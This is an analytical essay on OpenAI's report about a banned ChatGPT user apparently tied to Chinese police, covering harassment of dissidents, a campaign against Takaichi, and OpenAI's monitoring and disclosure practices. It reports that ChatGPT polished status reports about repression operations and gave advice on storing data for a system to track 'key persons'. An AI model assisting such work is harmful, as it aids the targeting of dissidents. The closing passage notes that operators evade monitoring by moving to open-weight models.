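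Li's experience shows why it is hard for police to protect dissidents. In 2023, Italian police invited Li to a meeting after Il Foglio wrote about a suspicious caller who had tried to get his home address. Harth and an acquaintance of Li's also attended. Months later, Li heard that state security officers had held the acquaintance for about 20 days during a family visit to China. According to an account reprinted by China Heritage, the officers knew about the meeting and had contact details for the Italian officer and everyone else present. They also allegedly told the acquaintance to collect information for them in Italy.

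If that is correct, reporting the harassment to the police gave the Chinese authorities something new to ask about. Dissidents need officers who will take their complaints seriously, and some assurance that the details will stay confidential and that the people who come with them will be safe.

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which later said it was reviewing OpenAI's findings, had taken up Li's case separately. In a letter to a foreign government, presumably Italy's, it asked for "quick and decisive steps to protect Li Ying" and for cooperation with the United States.

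Italian campaigners have used Li's case to argue that Italy needs to improve its protection systems. *Transnational Repression in Italy*, which the Italian Federation for Human Rights (FIDU) published after a series of events on the subject, presents the case alongside testimony from Belarusian, Iranian and Russian exiles. One shared problem is that some governments refuse to renew their critics' passports, which can leave exiles without valid papers or push them to go home. A Chinese prosecutor told Li's parents that his passport would be no problem if he stopped posting.

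FIDU also describes "the progressive destruction of trust within diaspora communities". The banned user listed stoking tensions among dissidents as one tactic, and the attempt to recruit Li's acquaintance shows another way to destroy trust. An exile who has reason to suspect a friend of informing on him can lose his friends even if nobody threatens them.

The Human Rights Foundation's *Protecting EU-Based Youth Activists and Diaspora Communities from China's Transnational Repression* (2026) notes that international law has no codified definition of transnational repression. As a result, a victim who deals with police in Italy, a platform in the United States and perhaps a consulate elsewhere cannot expect all of them to recognise the same problem.

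These requests were mainly addressed to governments, but the cases in the February report also raise the question of what AI companies and platforms owe the people they identify as targets. OpenAI looked at Hui's restricted profile almost three months before it published the report. Its account of the case does not mention contacting him or any of the others, and does not say whether the company told X about the alleged complaints. A private warning could have helped Hui appeal against the restriction, and would have let him say whether the contact details on the fake accounts were his.

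The dissidents have reason to question OpenAI as well as to thank it, because ChatGPT had polished status reports about operations against people like them. The unsigned statement on Li's behalf cites this polishing as evidence against the user but does not criticise OpenAI. Human Rights in China likewise accepted OpenAI's earlier findings without question. An American company's agreement is still valuable to people who have spent years trying to convince others that the Chinese police are behind their harassment.

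## How strong the evidence is

Mao Ning said she saw no basis for OpenAI's accusation, while the unsigned statement on Li Ying's behalf repeated the banned user's figures as documented facts. Both went beyond the evidence. A few of the user's claims match obscure but public online material. Others are consistent with what is publicly known but are unconfirmed. The most alarming claims have no support beyond the user's own account.

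OpenAI conceded much of this at the end of its account. It wrote that it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims" because some of the evidence was available only to the platforms and other claims concerned offline events.

### What investigators found online

OpenAI's investigators took details from the status reports, searched public websites for them, and compared the results with the user's description. A match is stronger evidence when the detail is unusual. A few posts about American tariffs would prove nothing, because many people in Japan worry about them, but a hashtag that almost nobody else uses is much harder to explain as a coincidence.

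| Support | The user's claim | What is public | Who else could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Operators launched a hashtag against Takaichi | The same rare hashtag, from late October 2025 | X, YouTube, Pixiv |
| Matched | Operators built a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" website about dissidents | The same words in revealscum.com's logo | The site's hosting company |
| Matched | A smear tied Wang Dan to two other dissidents | The same three names together on many sites | The platforms |
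| Consistent | Operators faked Jie Lijian's death | Rumours and an obituary from August 2023 | X |
| Consistent | False complaints got Hui Bo's account restricted | A restricted account | X |
| Consistent | Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five copies of Hui Bo's account, all dating from one day | Bluesky |
| User's word alone | One province had 300 operators | Nothing | The Chinese authorities |
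| User's word alone | Fake immigration officials warned a dissident | Nothing | The dissident |
| User's word alone | Operators sent forged court papers to a platform | Nothing | The platform |
| User's word alone | Operators asked Japanese influencers for support | Nothing | The influencers |

The lack of public evidence is no reason to reject the claims that rest on the user's word, because a private warning or an email to an influencer would leave nothing for investigators to find even if it had happened.

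A match is also weaker evidence if the detail was already public. Voice of America had reported the rumours of Jie's death in 2023, and OpenAI had published revealscum.com's address in May 2024, so somebody outside the operation could have read about both and included them in an invented report. These matches show that the user knew about the operations, but not that the user's colleagues ran them. The hashtag is better evidence because, as far as anyone knows, it was only days old when the user mentioned it.

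### The hashtag, step by step

In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan that included attacks on Takaichi over the far right and American tariffs. On 27 October, a new YouTube channel posted a video of her under the English title "Right-wing Symbiotes". The same day, a Pixiv account posted all five of its cartoons with the "right-wing symbiont" hashtag. A Blogspot account created in October carried memes about both themes. At the end of the month, the user gave ChatGPT the status report that mentioned the hashtag. Investigators later searched for the hashtag and found the posts.

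The simplest explanation is that the user knew the people who were posting, or was one of them. The user had already proposed the same lines of attack about two weeks earlier. OpenAI gave no exact date for the status report, so the posts may have come a few days before it. In theory, the user could have noticed the hashtag online and taken credit for it, but hardly anyone was seeing those posts.

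The YouTube channel posted the same video again on 6 November, this time under the original hashtag, and a third time on 18 November under the more idiomatic Japanese version. A stranger might copy a hashtag and improve its grammar, but would be unlikely to post it on the same channel, so OpenAI's conclusion that the operators had corrected their own wording is reasonable.

On 19 November, one day after the corrected version appeared on YouTube, an X account posted five tweets with the uncorrected hashtag and a sixth in the same style without it. The account's only earlier posts were nine replies in January insulting Li and Safeguard Defenders. Its use of the older wording suggests that the correction had not reached everyone, or that different people were working from shared material without much supervision.

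This account took part in both the campaign against Takaichi and the harassment of dissidents, which makes it the best public evidence that the two were connected. The banned user had described both, but anyone with access to the tweets can see the connection without relying on the user's word.

This is still only one X account with 15 known posts, and accounts can change hands. Meta found in 2023 that Spamouflage had apparently bought Facebook pages from spam operators in Vietnam and Bangladesh. One page switched abruptly from lingerie ads in Chinese to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan, according to Michigan Public's *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest* (2023). The X account's January posts already served Beijing's interests, so a sale between strangers is less likely here, but a contractor could have run the account for two clients.

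The posts also cannot show who gave the orders. Even the platforms, which see far more than the public, often cannot tell. Renée DiResta spent years analysing covert networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, using data that Twitter and other companies released after removing accounts. She writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that login patterns, device information and internet addresses might convince Twitter that a network operated from China, but did not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

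OpenAI had an apparent insider's written account of the work, which Twitter usually lacked. The account connects the posts to a unit in one province. The parts OpenAI has described do not include an order from a provincial police chief or a ministry in Beijing.

More posts may have existed than the handful investigators found. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. This would explain why so few posts were found, but it also makes the campaign's claimed size hard to test, because the removed accounts would have been the evidence. X and the other platforms could check their records for a wave of removals in late October. DiResta's team could once have requested that data and examined it independently. OpenAI published screenshots to illustrate its matches, but not a dataset.

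### The link to law enforcement

OpenAI did not explain why it considers the user to be "associated with Chinese law enforcement". Even a perfect match between the status reports and the posts would not prove that association, since a propaganda office, a military unit or a private company could also run fake accounts.

OpenAI gave no reasons for its identification in the February transnational repression case, but it did explain weaker claims in other cases. In the February case about a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, it noted that the users wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and were mostly active during Chinese business hours. Its June 2026 report described users who asked for risk assessments about protests, petitioners, traffic enforcement and crowd movements in Shanghai, in language typical of China's public security system, but said OpenAI could not establish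 exactly which institution they worked for.

OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing the clues it relied on. Publishing them would teach future users to hide them, and some, such as payment details or an uploaded document with a letterhead, could identify a person. But readers then have to trust OpenAI's judgement without being able to assess it.

OpenAI has not said whether its identification of the user depends on the status reports. The identification would independently support what the user wrote if it came from other records, such as how the user registered the account. It would not be a separate reason to believe the user if OpenAI concluded that the user worked with the police mainly because the user wrote about police operations.

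"Associated with" could describe a serving officer, a civilian employee or a contractor. A contractor is plausible because OpenAI found in June that staff at a private company had also used ChatGPT to polish work reports, apparently for provincial government clients. But the banned user wrote about arrests, interrogations and plain-clothes officers, which a marketing company would be less likely to cover.

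OpenAI also drew a conclusion about the whole country, writing that the evidence "suggests that Chinese law enforcement is implementing a strategy". The user mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces, but this is one person's account, and someone in a provincial office may know much less about other provinces than about their own.

### What Meta and American prosecutors had already found

The user's description is easier to believe because others had already reported similar operations. In 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage and, for the first time, tied the network's scattered activity to a single operation, according to *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023), a statement by its security chief.

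The company's full findings support one of the user's claims in particular. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) described groups of operators in many parts of China who appeared to receive internet access and instructions from a central source. Each group kept something like office hours, with bursts of posts in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, and breaks for lunch and supper. Groups hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers and posted identical "personal" comments, occasionally with a serial number still attached, as if someone had copied them from a list.

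That is roughly what outsiders would expect to see if provinces had equivalent teams, as the banned user claimed. Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages, so an effort involving hundreds of people is plausible. The user's figure of 300 operators in one province remains unconfirmed.

Meta did not publish its basis for the police link either, as Michigan Public noted at the time. The two companies' findings are also not fully independent. Ben Nimmo helped to identify Spamouflage in 2019 while at the research firm Graphika, was the lead author of Meta's 2023 report, and presented OpenAI's findings in 2026. His experience gives his judgement weight, but if he is wrong about who runs the network, both companies' findings could repeat his mistake. Researchers at Google, the security firm Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute have also studied the network, so the evidence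 that it exists does not depend on him.

The match with revealscum.com has a similar limitation. Anyone could compare the site's logo with the phrase that OpenAI quoted, but the site's link to Spamouflage comes from an earlier OpenAI case study, and only OpenAI has seen the prompts behind that study and the February 2026 report.

American prosecutors provide the most independent support. In 2023 they charged 34 officers of China's national police with harassing Chinese people living in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group, based at a Ministry of Public Security facility in Beijing. They allegedly created thousands of fake personas, sent death threats to one critic, and drowned out a dissident's video conference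 with loud music and screams.

The investigators obtained a guide for new members of the group. It explained how to create fake accounts using temporary email addresses and how to avoid appearing to flood a platform. They also found instructions from ministry headquarters on what to write about. OpenAI's case lacks this kind of documentary evidence of orders from above.

The banned user described many of the methods alleged in the charges, including fake accounts and attacks on livestreams. But the charges concern a group in Beijing several years earlier, so they cannot confirm what a provincial team did in 2025. The charges are also still unproven, and a court may never test the evidence because the defendants remain at large and are believed to be in China.

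An impostor could have used these charges and Meta's report, which were public, to make a fictional police unit sound realistic. It is harder to explain how an impostor would have known about a nearly invisible hashtag, or why they would have spent so long asking ChatGPT to improve dull internal paperwork.

### A different network attacking Takaichi

A day after OpenAI published its findings, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) released a study of more than 330 fake accounts. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) divides the accounts into six clusters, one of which portrayed Takaichi as corrupt and militaristic. The timing makes it easy to mistake the two publications for reports on the same campaign.

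The FDD and OpenAI reports probably describe different campaigns. FDD followed the accounts in its report between December 2025 and February 2026, whereas OpenAI's last dated check was in November. FDD called the network it found "previously unreported" and did not link it to the banned user or mention the hashtag. The accounts in that network that attacked Takaichi accused her of corruption and, according to BusinessWorld, of being backed by a cult. OpenAI did not include either accusation among the themes it described.

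The largest cluster, with 151 accounts, targeted Americans and blamed Donald Trump for the fentanyl crisis. Others dealt with Taiwan, Uyghur activists, the election in Honduras and protests in the Philippines. FDD attributed the network to China because its messages followed the Chinese government's positions, its accounts were busiest during Chinese business hours, and X's location feature placed several of them in Hong Kong or showed they had connected through the Chinese Android app.

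FDD's researcher thought the network was probably part of Spamouflage, and OpenAI saw similarities between Spamouflage and the October campaign, so the network and the campaign may be distantly related. The study is good evidence that people in China ran more than one covert campaign against Takaichi within a few months, but it doesn't show whether the banned user told the truth.

### A large effort with a small audience

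Almost nobody saw the posts against Takaichi that OpenAI found. As of 28 November, none of the videos on the YouTube channel had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Most of the tweets had no likes, replies or reposts, and OpenAI thought many of the posts had probably never reached a real audience.

The user's own figures for a wider set of operations are not much better. Under 0.3% of posts drew more than 300 shares or comments, and some of those reactions may have come from the operation's other accounts.

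Low engagement is normal for covert campaigns. DiResta describes six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. She writes that evidence of a campaign's effort is not evidence of its impact.

New accounts are also a poor way to reach people. In the February case about the Russian network Rybar, a user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and investigators found six of them on different accounts. The tweet posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. The campaign against Takaichi seems to have relied largely on accounts created that October, which had no time to build a following.

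Counting likes can understate how many people saw a post. One tweet in the FDD network that accused Takaichi of being in a cult got only two likes but over 1,000 views, BusinessWorld reported. Six accounts with fewer than ten followers each attracted nearly 18,000 views for posts about Trump and fentanyl. FDD believes fake replies and reposts caused X's algorithm to recommend them. Some of the views presumably came from the fake accounts. For the October campaign, however, OpenAI had view counts from YouTube and Pixiv, and these were very low.

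OpenAI did not rate the Chinese case on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond their own accounts, and it did not explain why. It did rate the other three influence operations in the February report. Two reached the low end of category 4 because news websites had published their articles, and the Rybar network was at the top of category 3. In 2024, OpenAI had put Spamouflage in category 2 because it posted on many platforms without significant amplification by outsiders. The visible part of the campaign against Takaichi would fit that category too.

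That kind of rating would have made little sense for the rest of the case. Low engagement is strong evidence that the campaign against Takaichi failed, because an attempt to change Japanese voters' minds fails if only four people watch the video. But it is almost no evidence about what happened to people like Hui or Li, since a threat can frighten a dissident even if nobody else reads it. Threatening direct messages have no public view count, and a false complaint to X's moderators can do damage without the public ever seeing it.

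Better evidence of harm would include what the targets say, whether they stopped posting, and what the platforms did to their accounts. The evidence for the best-documented harm to Li comes from his own testimony, not from the status reports.

### Why the status reports might exaggerate

The user was writing for superiors, who would have wanted to read about progress. The Justice Department alleged that the 912 group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several fake personas without being caught. An officer in such a system has reason to exaggerate the number of accounts, platforms and tactics, and a superior in Beijing cannot easily check.

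Nimmo raised a related possibility in 2023. He told Michigan Public that because so few people saw the posts, one had to ask whether the operators were trying to reach an audience or just to show their paymasters that they were posting a lot. If it was the latter, the volume of activity may be real even though they posted largely to have something to report.

The user admitted that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts and that few posts had attracted attention. The security official whom the user quoted conceded that the attempt with the forged court papers had not been completed. People rarely invent their own failures, so these admissions make the status reports somewhat more credible. Claims of success deserve more caution because the user had more incentive to exaggerate them. This is especially true of claims that dissidents had fallen silent, which a superior would have found the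 most impressive and the hardest to check.

An earlier case suggests that internal documents of this kind can describe methods accurately. Michigan Public reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had found the "Sneer Review" network's behaviour on social media "closely mirrored" the procedures in a performance review its operators had written with ChatGPT. But the review was meant to please a boss, so the case supports the banned user's descriptions of tactics more than the user's numbers.

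### What changed in the news coverage

Many of the news stories overstated the evidence, most often about who the user was. Lyngaas, Jiji Press, BusinessWorld and NTD called the user an official, which rules out a contractor. CyberScoop did the same in its first sentence, and its subheading said a law enforcement agency had uploaded the reports. The article correctly said there was evidence of only one account, but then described it as "used by the agency". The Washington Examiner also linked the account to an agency. Reuters wrote of "accounts" linked to law enforcement, though OpenAI had found only one.

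A single person who pastes an agency's reports into a foreign chatbot may be breaking the agency's rules rather than acting on its behalf. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that the user's superiors knew about the uploads.

A second group of errors concerned what ChatGPT did. The Washington Examiner said the account had been "using the technology to undermine" Takaichi, although ChatGPT had refused to help with the plan. Just before its account of the fake immigration officials, NTD wrote that people linked to China had used OpenAI's tools to draft political content and create online personas. That description fits some other cases in the February report, but in this one OpenAI believed that the posts it found had come from elsewhere. NTD also attributed to the report two sentences about AI increasing "productivity and scale" that do not appear in it. They may have come from another OpenAI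 statement.

The mistake then entered a public database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to summarise news stories. Its entry *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* describes one user as several officials and says that "AI-enabled actions" caused real-world harm, listing the fake immigration officials and the false death notices. Nobody has shown that the operators used AI for either. The entry also cites victims of dating scams, who belong to a different case, to justify classifying this one as an incident. The page warns that its text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views.

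Khabarhub combined separate investigations. It presented the accounts FDD identified as further evidence of the scale "of the operation", as though the banned user's colleagues had run them. It also quoted the Chinese embassy in Washington calling the findings "groundless" without explaining that the embassy was responding to FDD.

Other outlets were more careful. Taiwan News wrote that the user was "allegedly associated with" law enforcement, and noted that ChatGPT had not generated the posts and that nobody had fully carried out the attempt involving forged court documents. Savov kept OpenAI's wording about the user and reported both the refusal and the editing. His headline mentioned only the refusal, which makes ChatGPT look better than the full record does.

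OpenAI also described the case less precisely in June, when it wrote that the user had "tried to use ChatGPT to plan" the operations and listed the harassment of dissidents and the impersonation of Americans alongside the campaign against Takaichi. The February report describes a request for help with planning only for the Takaichi campaign. The user told ChatGPT about the other operations when asking it to edit status reports.

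## Whether AI companies should act as intelligence sources

If OpenAI had closed the banned user's account and kept quiet, nobody outside the company would have known about the status reports. Its investigators argue that they catch operations others have missed. But a person can believe everything in the February report and still object to relying on an AI company for this kind of information.

### What an AI company can see

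Social media companies can see an influence operation's accounts, posts and login records, while outside researchers mostly see only the posts. Neither usually sees the plans written before the posts or the reports sent to superiors afterwards. AI companies sometimes see these documents because operators use AI models to help write them.

A Russian case from October 2026 shows the advantage even more clearly than the Chinese one. OpenAI banned a group that was trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The group appeared to control a fake research platform called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*,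 reported that the center's Latin American employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and that much of what it published was their own original research. Anyone studying the center from outside would therefore have found real people doing honest work.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR he thought the operatives were using AI as a shortcut, like many other office workers, "but in this case it helped get them caught" (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Investigators could also check specific boasts in the internal reports. OpenAI found that the Russians had sometimes taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

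The other argument for disclosure is that outsiders can use what the company publishes. In a discussion that OpenAI (2026) posted online on 25 June, Ben Nimmo said that when the company began its reports in early 2024, many people were speculating about how criminals and governments might use AI, but there was little information about how they actually used it. The reports show what the company is seeing and, by implication, what it isn't. They have often made the threat look smaller, since many of the operations attracted almost no audience.

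Nimmo's best example of the benefits involved a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write flirtatious messages. OpenAI banned the network in late 2024 and passed information to Meta. Meta then took down far more than OpenAI had told it about, publicly credited OpenAI with the initial lead, and sent back information that helped OpenAI find more scam centers. OpenAI also uses information from other companies. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a tip from WhatsApp, which Meta owns. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI (2025) used a published Anthropic report to connect an operation with one it had already banned.

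In the Cambodian case, Meta could confirm the lead from its own records. No platform seems to have published a similar investigation of the banned user's operations, so the public has not had that kind of confirmation of OpenAI's lead.

### Who checks the company

OpenAI decides which cases to publish, which of a user's words to quote and how to describe the rest. Outsiders cannot examine the cases it leaves out. Its investigators say they have to present their evidence to colleagues, consider whether the suspect might just be an ordinary person with political opinions, and get internal approval. They sometimes drop a case halfway through. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI employees carry out all of them.

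OpenAI has at least not limited its takedowns to operations by America's rivals. Nimmo mentioned that it had also taken down domestic operations in Rwanda and the Philippines. A case against an American agency would be a harder test of its independence.

Journalists could provide some of the missing scrutiny, but many have relied on OpenAI alone. The linguist Emily Bender made this complaint about NPR's coverage of an earlier threat report in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter in 2025. Coverage of the February report can also make one source look like several. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* cites OpenAI's report, Axios and an expert who spoke to CNN. But Axios was reporting what OpenAI had said, and the expert, Michael Horowitz, commented on the findings without investigating them himself.

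This criticism applies to journalists as much as to OpenAI, and journalists can do better, as NPR did when it covered the October 2026 report. It interviewed Linvill and asked news sites about articles they had published by authors whom Iranian operatives had invented. It also cited a Peruvian outlet's report of a school event about Ukraine, of the kind that Russian operatives claimed to have tricked schools into holding. Those operations left articles that reporters could check and editors they could contact. The February case left less to check, but reporters could still have asked the dissidents and platforms that OpenAI named.

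### A conflict of interest

Bender also argued that OpenAI's reports on China help its lobbying, because technology companies often tell the US government that regulation would make it harder for them to compete with China. OpenAI's security and political work overlap. IT Brew (2025) noted that the October 2025 threat report referred to OpenAI's own submission to the White House. OpenAI's newsletter of 25 February, in which Sasha Baker presented the China case, was labelled "AI for DC" and promoted the company's call for a national AI education strategy that would "secure America's continued leadership".

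News stories can mix the two further. NTD followed its account of the harassment campaign with Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek. Harassing an exile is very different wrongdoing from copying a competitor's product, and American AI companies have a commercial interest only in stopping the copying.

OpenAI had no obvious financial stake in Takaichi's reputation or in whether Hui Bo could use his X account, though it benefited from looking like a defender of democracy. It had a clearer financial stake in its report of 10 June 2026, which exposed Chinese accounts that were criticising data centers. OpenAI wants to build many more data centers in the United States, and CyberScoop pointed out in its coverage that the company "is not a neutral party".

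#### The data center and tariff campaigns

OpenAI called one of the two cases "Data Center Bandwagon". The users, probably contractors for provincial governments, were the same ones who had asked for insults about Li Ying. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments and comic strips, which fake accounts posing as ordinary Americans then posted on X. Many of these were about a power grid operator's capacity auctions, which pay electricity producers to have enough supply available in future. The posts blamed data centers for higher auction prices and said households were paying for the increase.

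The accounts linked to legitimate news stories, and one request drew on a regional newspaper's reporting. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) said in its headline that the campaign had used "facts that happen to be true". OpenAI did not dispute the facts and called the debate legitimate. It objected to people in China posing as Americans, which holds even if every post was accurate.

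The other case, "Tech and Tariffs", involved political cartoons about Donald Trump and comments accusing the United States of trying to dominate technology. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI connected the accounts to others on X that claimed ChatGPT had exposed their personal data, which OpenAI said was entirely false.

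OpenAI was both the investigator and the target. None of the posts about leaked data appeared to come from its models, so it had to use public behaviour to connect them to the banned accounts. The accounts that posted about the leak had repeatedly interacted with accounts that posted the operation's material, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same tweet within a few hours. X had independently suspended the accounts that quoted the tweet, which supports the view that they were fake. But outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the leak never happened.

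#### How OpenAI handled its own stake

OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaigns' reach. It found that most of the posts had "little or no observable engagement", which the chairman of the House Select Committee on China restated as "no authentic engagement". CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2, the two lowest on the six-point Breakout Scale. Albert Zhang, who works with Nimmo, said that some tweets had about three views, which he suspected came from himself, Nimmo, and the operator checking that the post had gone up.

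Nimmo also told reporters in a briefing that "the debate existed already," according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. Axios also cited a poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centers in their area and 40% supported them. A company that wanted to dismiss this opposition as foreign propaganda would have had good reason to exaggerate the campaign's success.

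OpenAI was less restrained about what the campaigns meant. In the report's introduction, it wrote that economic growth, America's lead in technology and the wider system of "democratic AI" all depended partly on data centers and similar infrastructure. OpenAI also compared itself to Lynas, a rare-earths company that fake pro-Beijing accounts attacked in 2022 over a planned plant in Texas. The comparison is reasonable, since both are private companies in industries that Beijing considers strategic. But the report in effect presents OpenAI's building plans as part of the national interest, and it never mentions that OpenAI itself is building data centers.

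OpenAI went further in its public discussion of the report. The host, Chris Nicholson of the company's global affairs staff, suggested that influence operations might be making Americans "oppose things that might deliver life-saving cures". He also joked about why "all of these grandmas in Pensacola care about data centers in Texas". But he said there were legitimate views on both sides of the debate, and Zhang stressed that people had worried about data centers long before the operation began. Zhang also advised the audience to ask who is speaking in a debate and whether they have financial interests. By that standard, OpenAI should have disclosed its own interest in the report.

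Some who used the findings were less careful than Nimmo. Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), implied that the accounts had had an effect. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) said the operators were working "on behalf of Beijing", but OpenAI had described one group as probable contractors for provincial governments and could not establish who the other group worked for. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) predicted that the report would strengthen claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate.

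The report's factual findings held up better than its presentation. OpenAI published evidence that weakened the conclusion most convenient for its business, which is a reason to take its investigators seriously. Beijing's charge of bias, which treats all the findings as groundless, does not explain why OpenAI would publish such evidence. Still, a company with so much at stake could have asked an outsider to confirm the results, and the report gives no sign that it did.

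### Looking through users' conversations

OpenAI can only find people like the banned user by looking at what its customers type. Nimmo explained that refusals by the model are not enough, because an American who wants help with a tweet about a candidate and a Chinese police employee who wants a tweet for a fake account may make almost the same request. Refusing every request for a political tweet would be excessive, so investigators look for clues such as the user's language, time zone and other requests.

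In the tariff case in the June report, for example, a user asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts. The model didn't suggest ways to collect the data, but it wrote about 500 words of advice on storing and managing it. An investigator who knew what else the account had been doing would have recognised the purpose more easily.

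AI agents now do much of the searching. Zhang said that an agent was going through the company's data for him as he spoke, and that he might arrive at work to find five possible cases waiting. Nimmo said this had greatly reduced the number of false leads that people have to look at. This benefits innocent users, whose chats are less likely to be read by an employee. The agents also let OpenAI search on a scale that would be impossible for human investigators.

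Bender objects that this makes large-scale surveillance by an unaccountable company seem normal. She wrote that OpenAI presents itself as providing intelligence in the national interest, but it can search without a warrant. Users may also not realise that they are creating a permanent written record, which often includes information about other people who never agreed to it.

OpenAI has good reason to monitor its users, because it has to enforce its own rules and an unmonitored chatbot would be very useful to a police force that wanted to track dissidents. The case for passing information to a government is weaker, because the government may learn things it would otherwise have needed a warrant to get. The risk of error is also higher for some users than for others. A Chinese exile in Europe might write in Chinese, use a VPN, ask about Li Ying and want help with an angry political post in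 English. Some of the same signals could point to a police operator, so a mistake could close a dissident's account or let strangers read their private conversations.

### When OpenAI tells the authorities

In February 2026, OpenAI was also facing criticism for telling the authorities too little. It had banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 over posts about gun violence but had not told the police. More than seven months later, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia.

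OpenAI described how it made the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026).

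OpenAI sent its commitments to Solomon on 26 February, the day after it published the report on the banned user. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that it promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence. The company said it had made its threshold "more flexible" several months earlier, Global News reported. Its new rules take into account that a user may not mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Under these rules, it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account to the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, DW reported.

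These rules work reasonably well for a lone gunman, because the local police are the obvious people to call, but they help little when the suspect may work for the police. OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar threshold for state repression, or to have said whom it would tell if the target lived in Italy, the user was in China and the harassment was on an American platform.

Its reports from 2026 vary in how much they disclose about this:

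| Case | Published | Whom OpenAI said it had told |
|---|---|---|
| Banned user linked to Chinese law enforcement | 25 February | Nobody mentioned |
| Data center and tariff campaigns | 10 June | Nobody mentioned |
| Cambodian scam operation | 31 July | Industry partners and relevant authorities |
| Russian fake institute | 25 August | Nobody mentioned |
| Russian and Iranian "false front" operations | 8 October | Relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny |

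The August case, about a fake institute that claimed to be based in Israel, raises the question of how AI companies should deal with victims as well as governments. The institute's website used the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and presented her as an expert on migration. OpenAI named her to expose the deception but did not say whether anyone had contacted her first.

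#### Whether Japan and the dissidents had a warning

OpenAI has not said whether it warned the Japanese government before publishing the February report, and the quoted remarks from Tokyo don't show whether it did. A private warning is possible, since the company says it shares findings with partners where appropriate, and both sides might have preferred to keep such a conversation confidential. There is no public evidence that any of the dissidents received a warning.

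A little over four months passed between the request about Takaichi in mid-October and the report on 25 February. OpenAI did not explain the gap, but its publishing schedule probably accounts for much of it. Its main threat reports came out in February, June and October 2025, then in February and June 2026. The request came just after the October report, so the next regular one was four months away. Investigators were also still checking public posts about the China case at the end of November, and on 26 January OpenAI recorded follower numbers for the Russian case in the same report.

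OpenAI has since published some cases separately, which may be faster. The August report on the fake institute came out 39 days after 17 July, the latest date it gives for a check of the website. The equivalent gap for the banned user was 87 days.

The wait mattered in Japan because Takaichi fought a general election on 8 February. If OpenAI had published in January, voters would have learned about a foreign plan to discredit her, but an American company would also have given a candidate a helpful story during the campaign. A private warning to the government would have avoided that problem, although Takaichi led that government. The dissidents were not standing for election, so there was less reason to make them wait.

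#### How other companies handle it

Anthropic moved faster in a Chinese case in 2025. In mid-September it detected hackers using its Claude models, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and published an account in mid-November. It said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities while still investigating. The choice is easier in hacking cases, because a company that learns of an intrusion can act immediately.

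There is also precedent for warning individuals. Google has warned Gmail users since 2012 when it suspects that state-backed attackers are targeting them, and Microsoft later adopted a similar policy. Both companies send these warnings without waiting until they are ready to publish a report.

An AI company would have to word its warnings differently, since it may know only that a user has claimed to be harassing someone. The claim could be false, and a message that the Chinese police have a file on you is frightening. But people like Hui Bo already knew that somebody was harassing them, and they could have used the information to keep evidence or speak to the police.

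### Pushing operators towards open-weight models

Operators who are banned learn that writing reports in ChatGPT is risky, and others learn the same when OpenAI publishes the case. Operators can then avoid OpenAI's monitoring by switching to open-weight models, as the banned user's colleagues had apparently begun to do before the February report.

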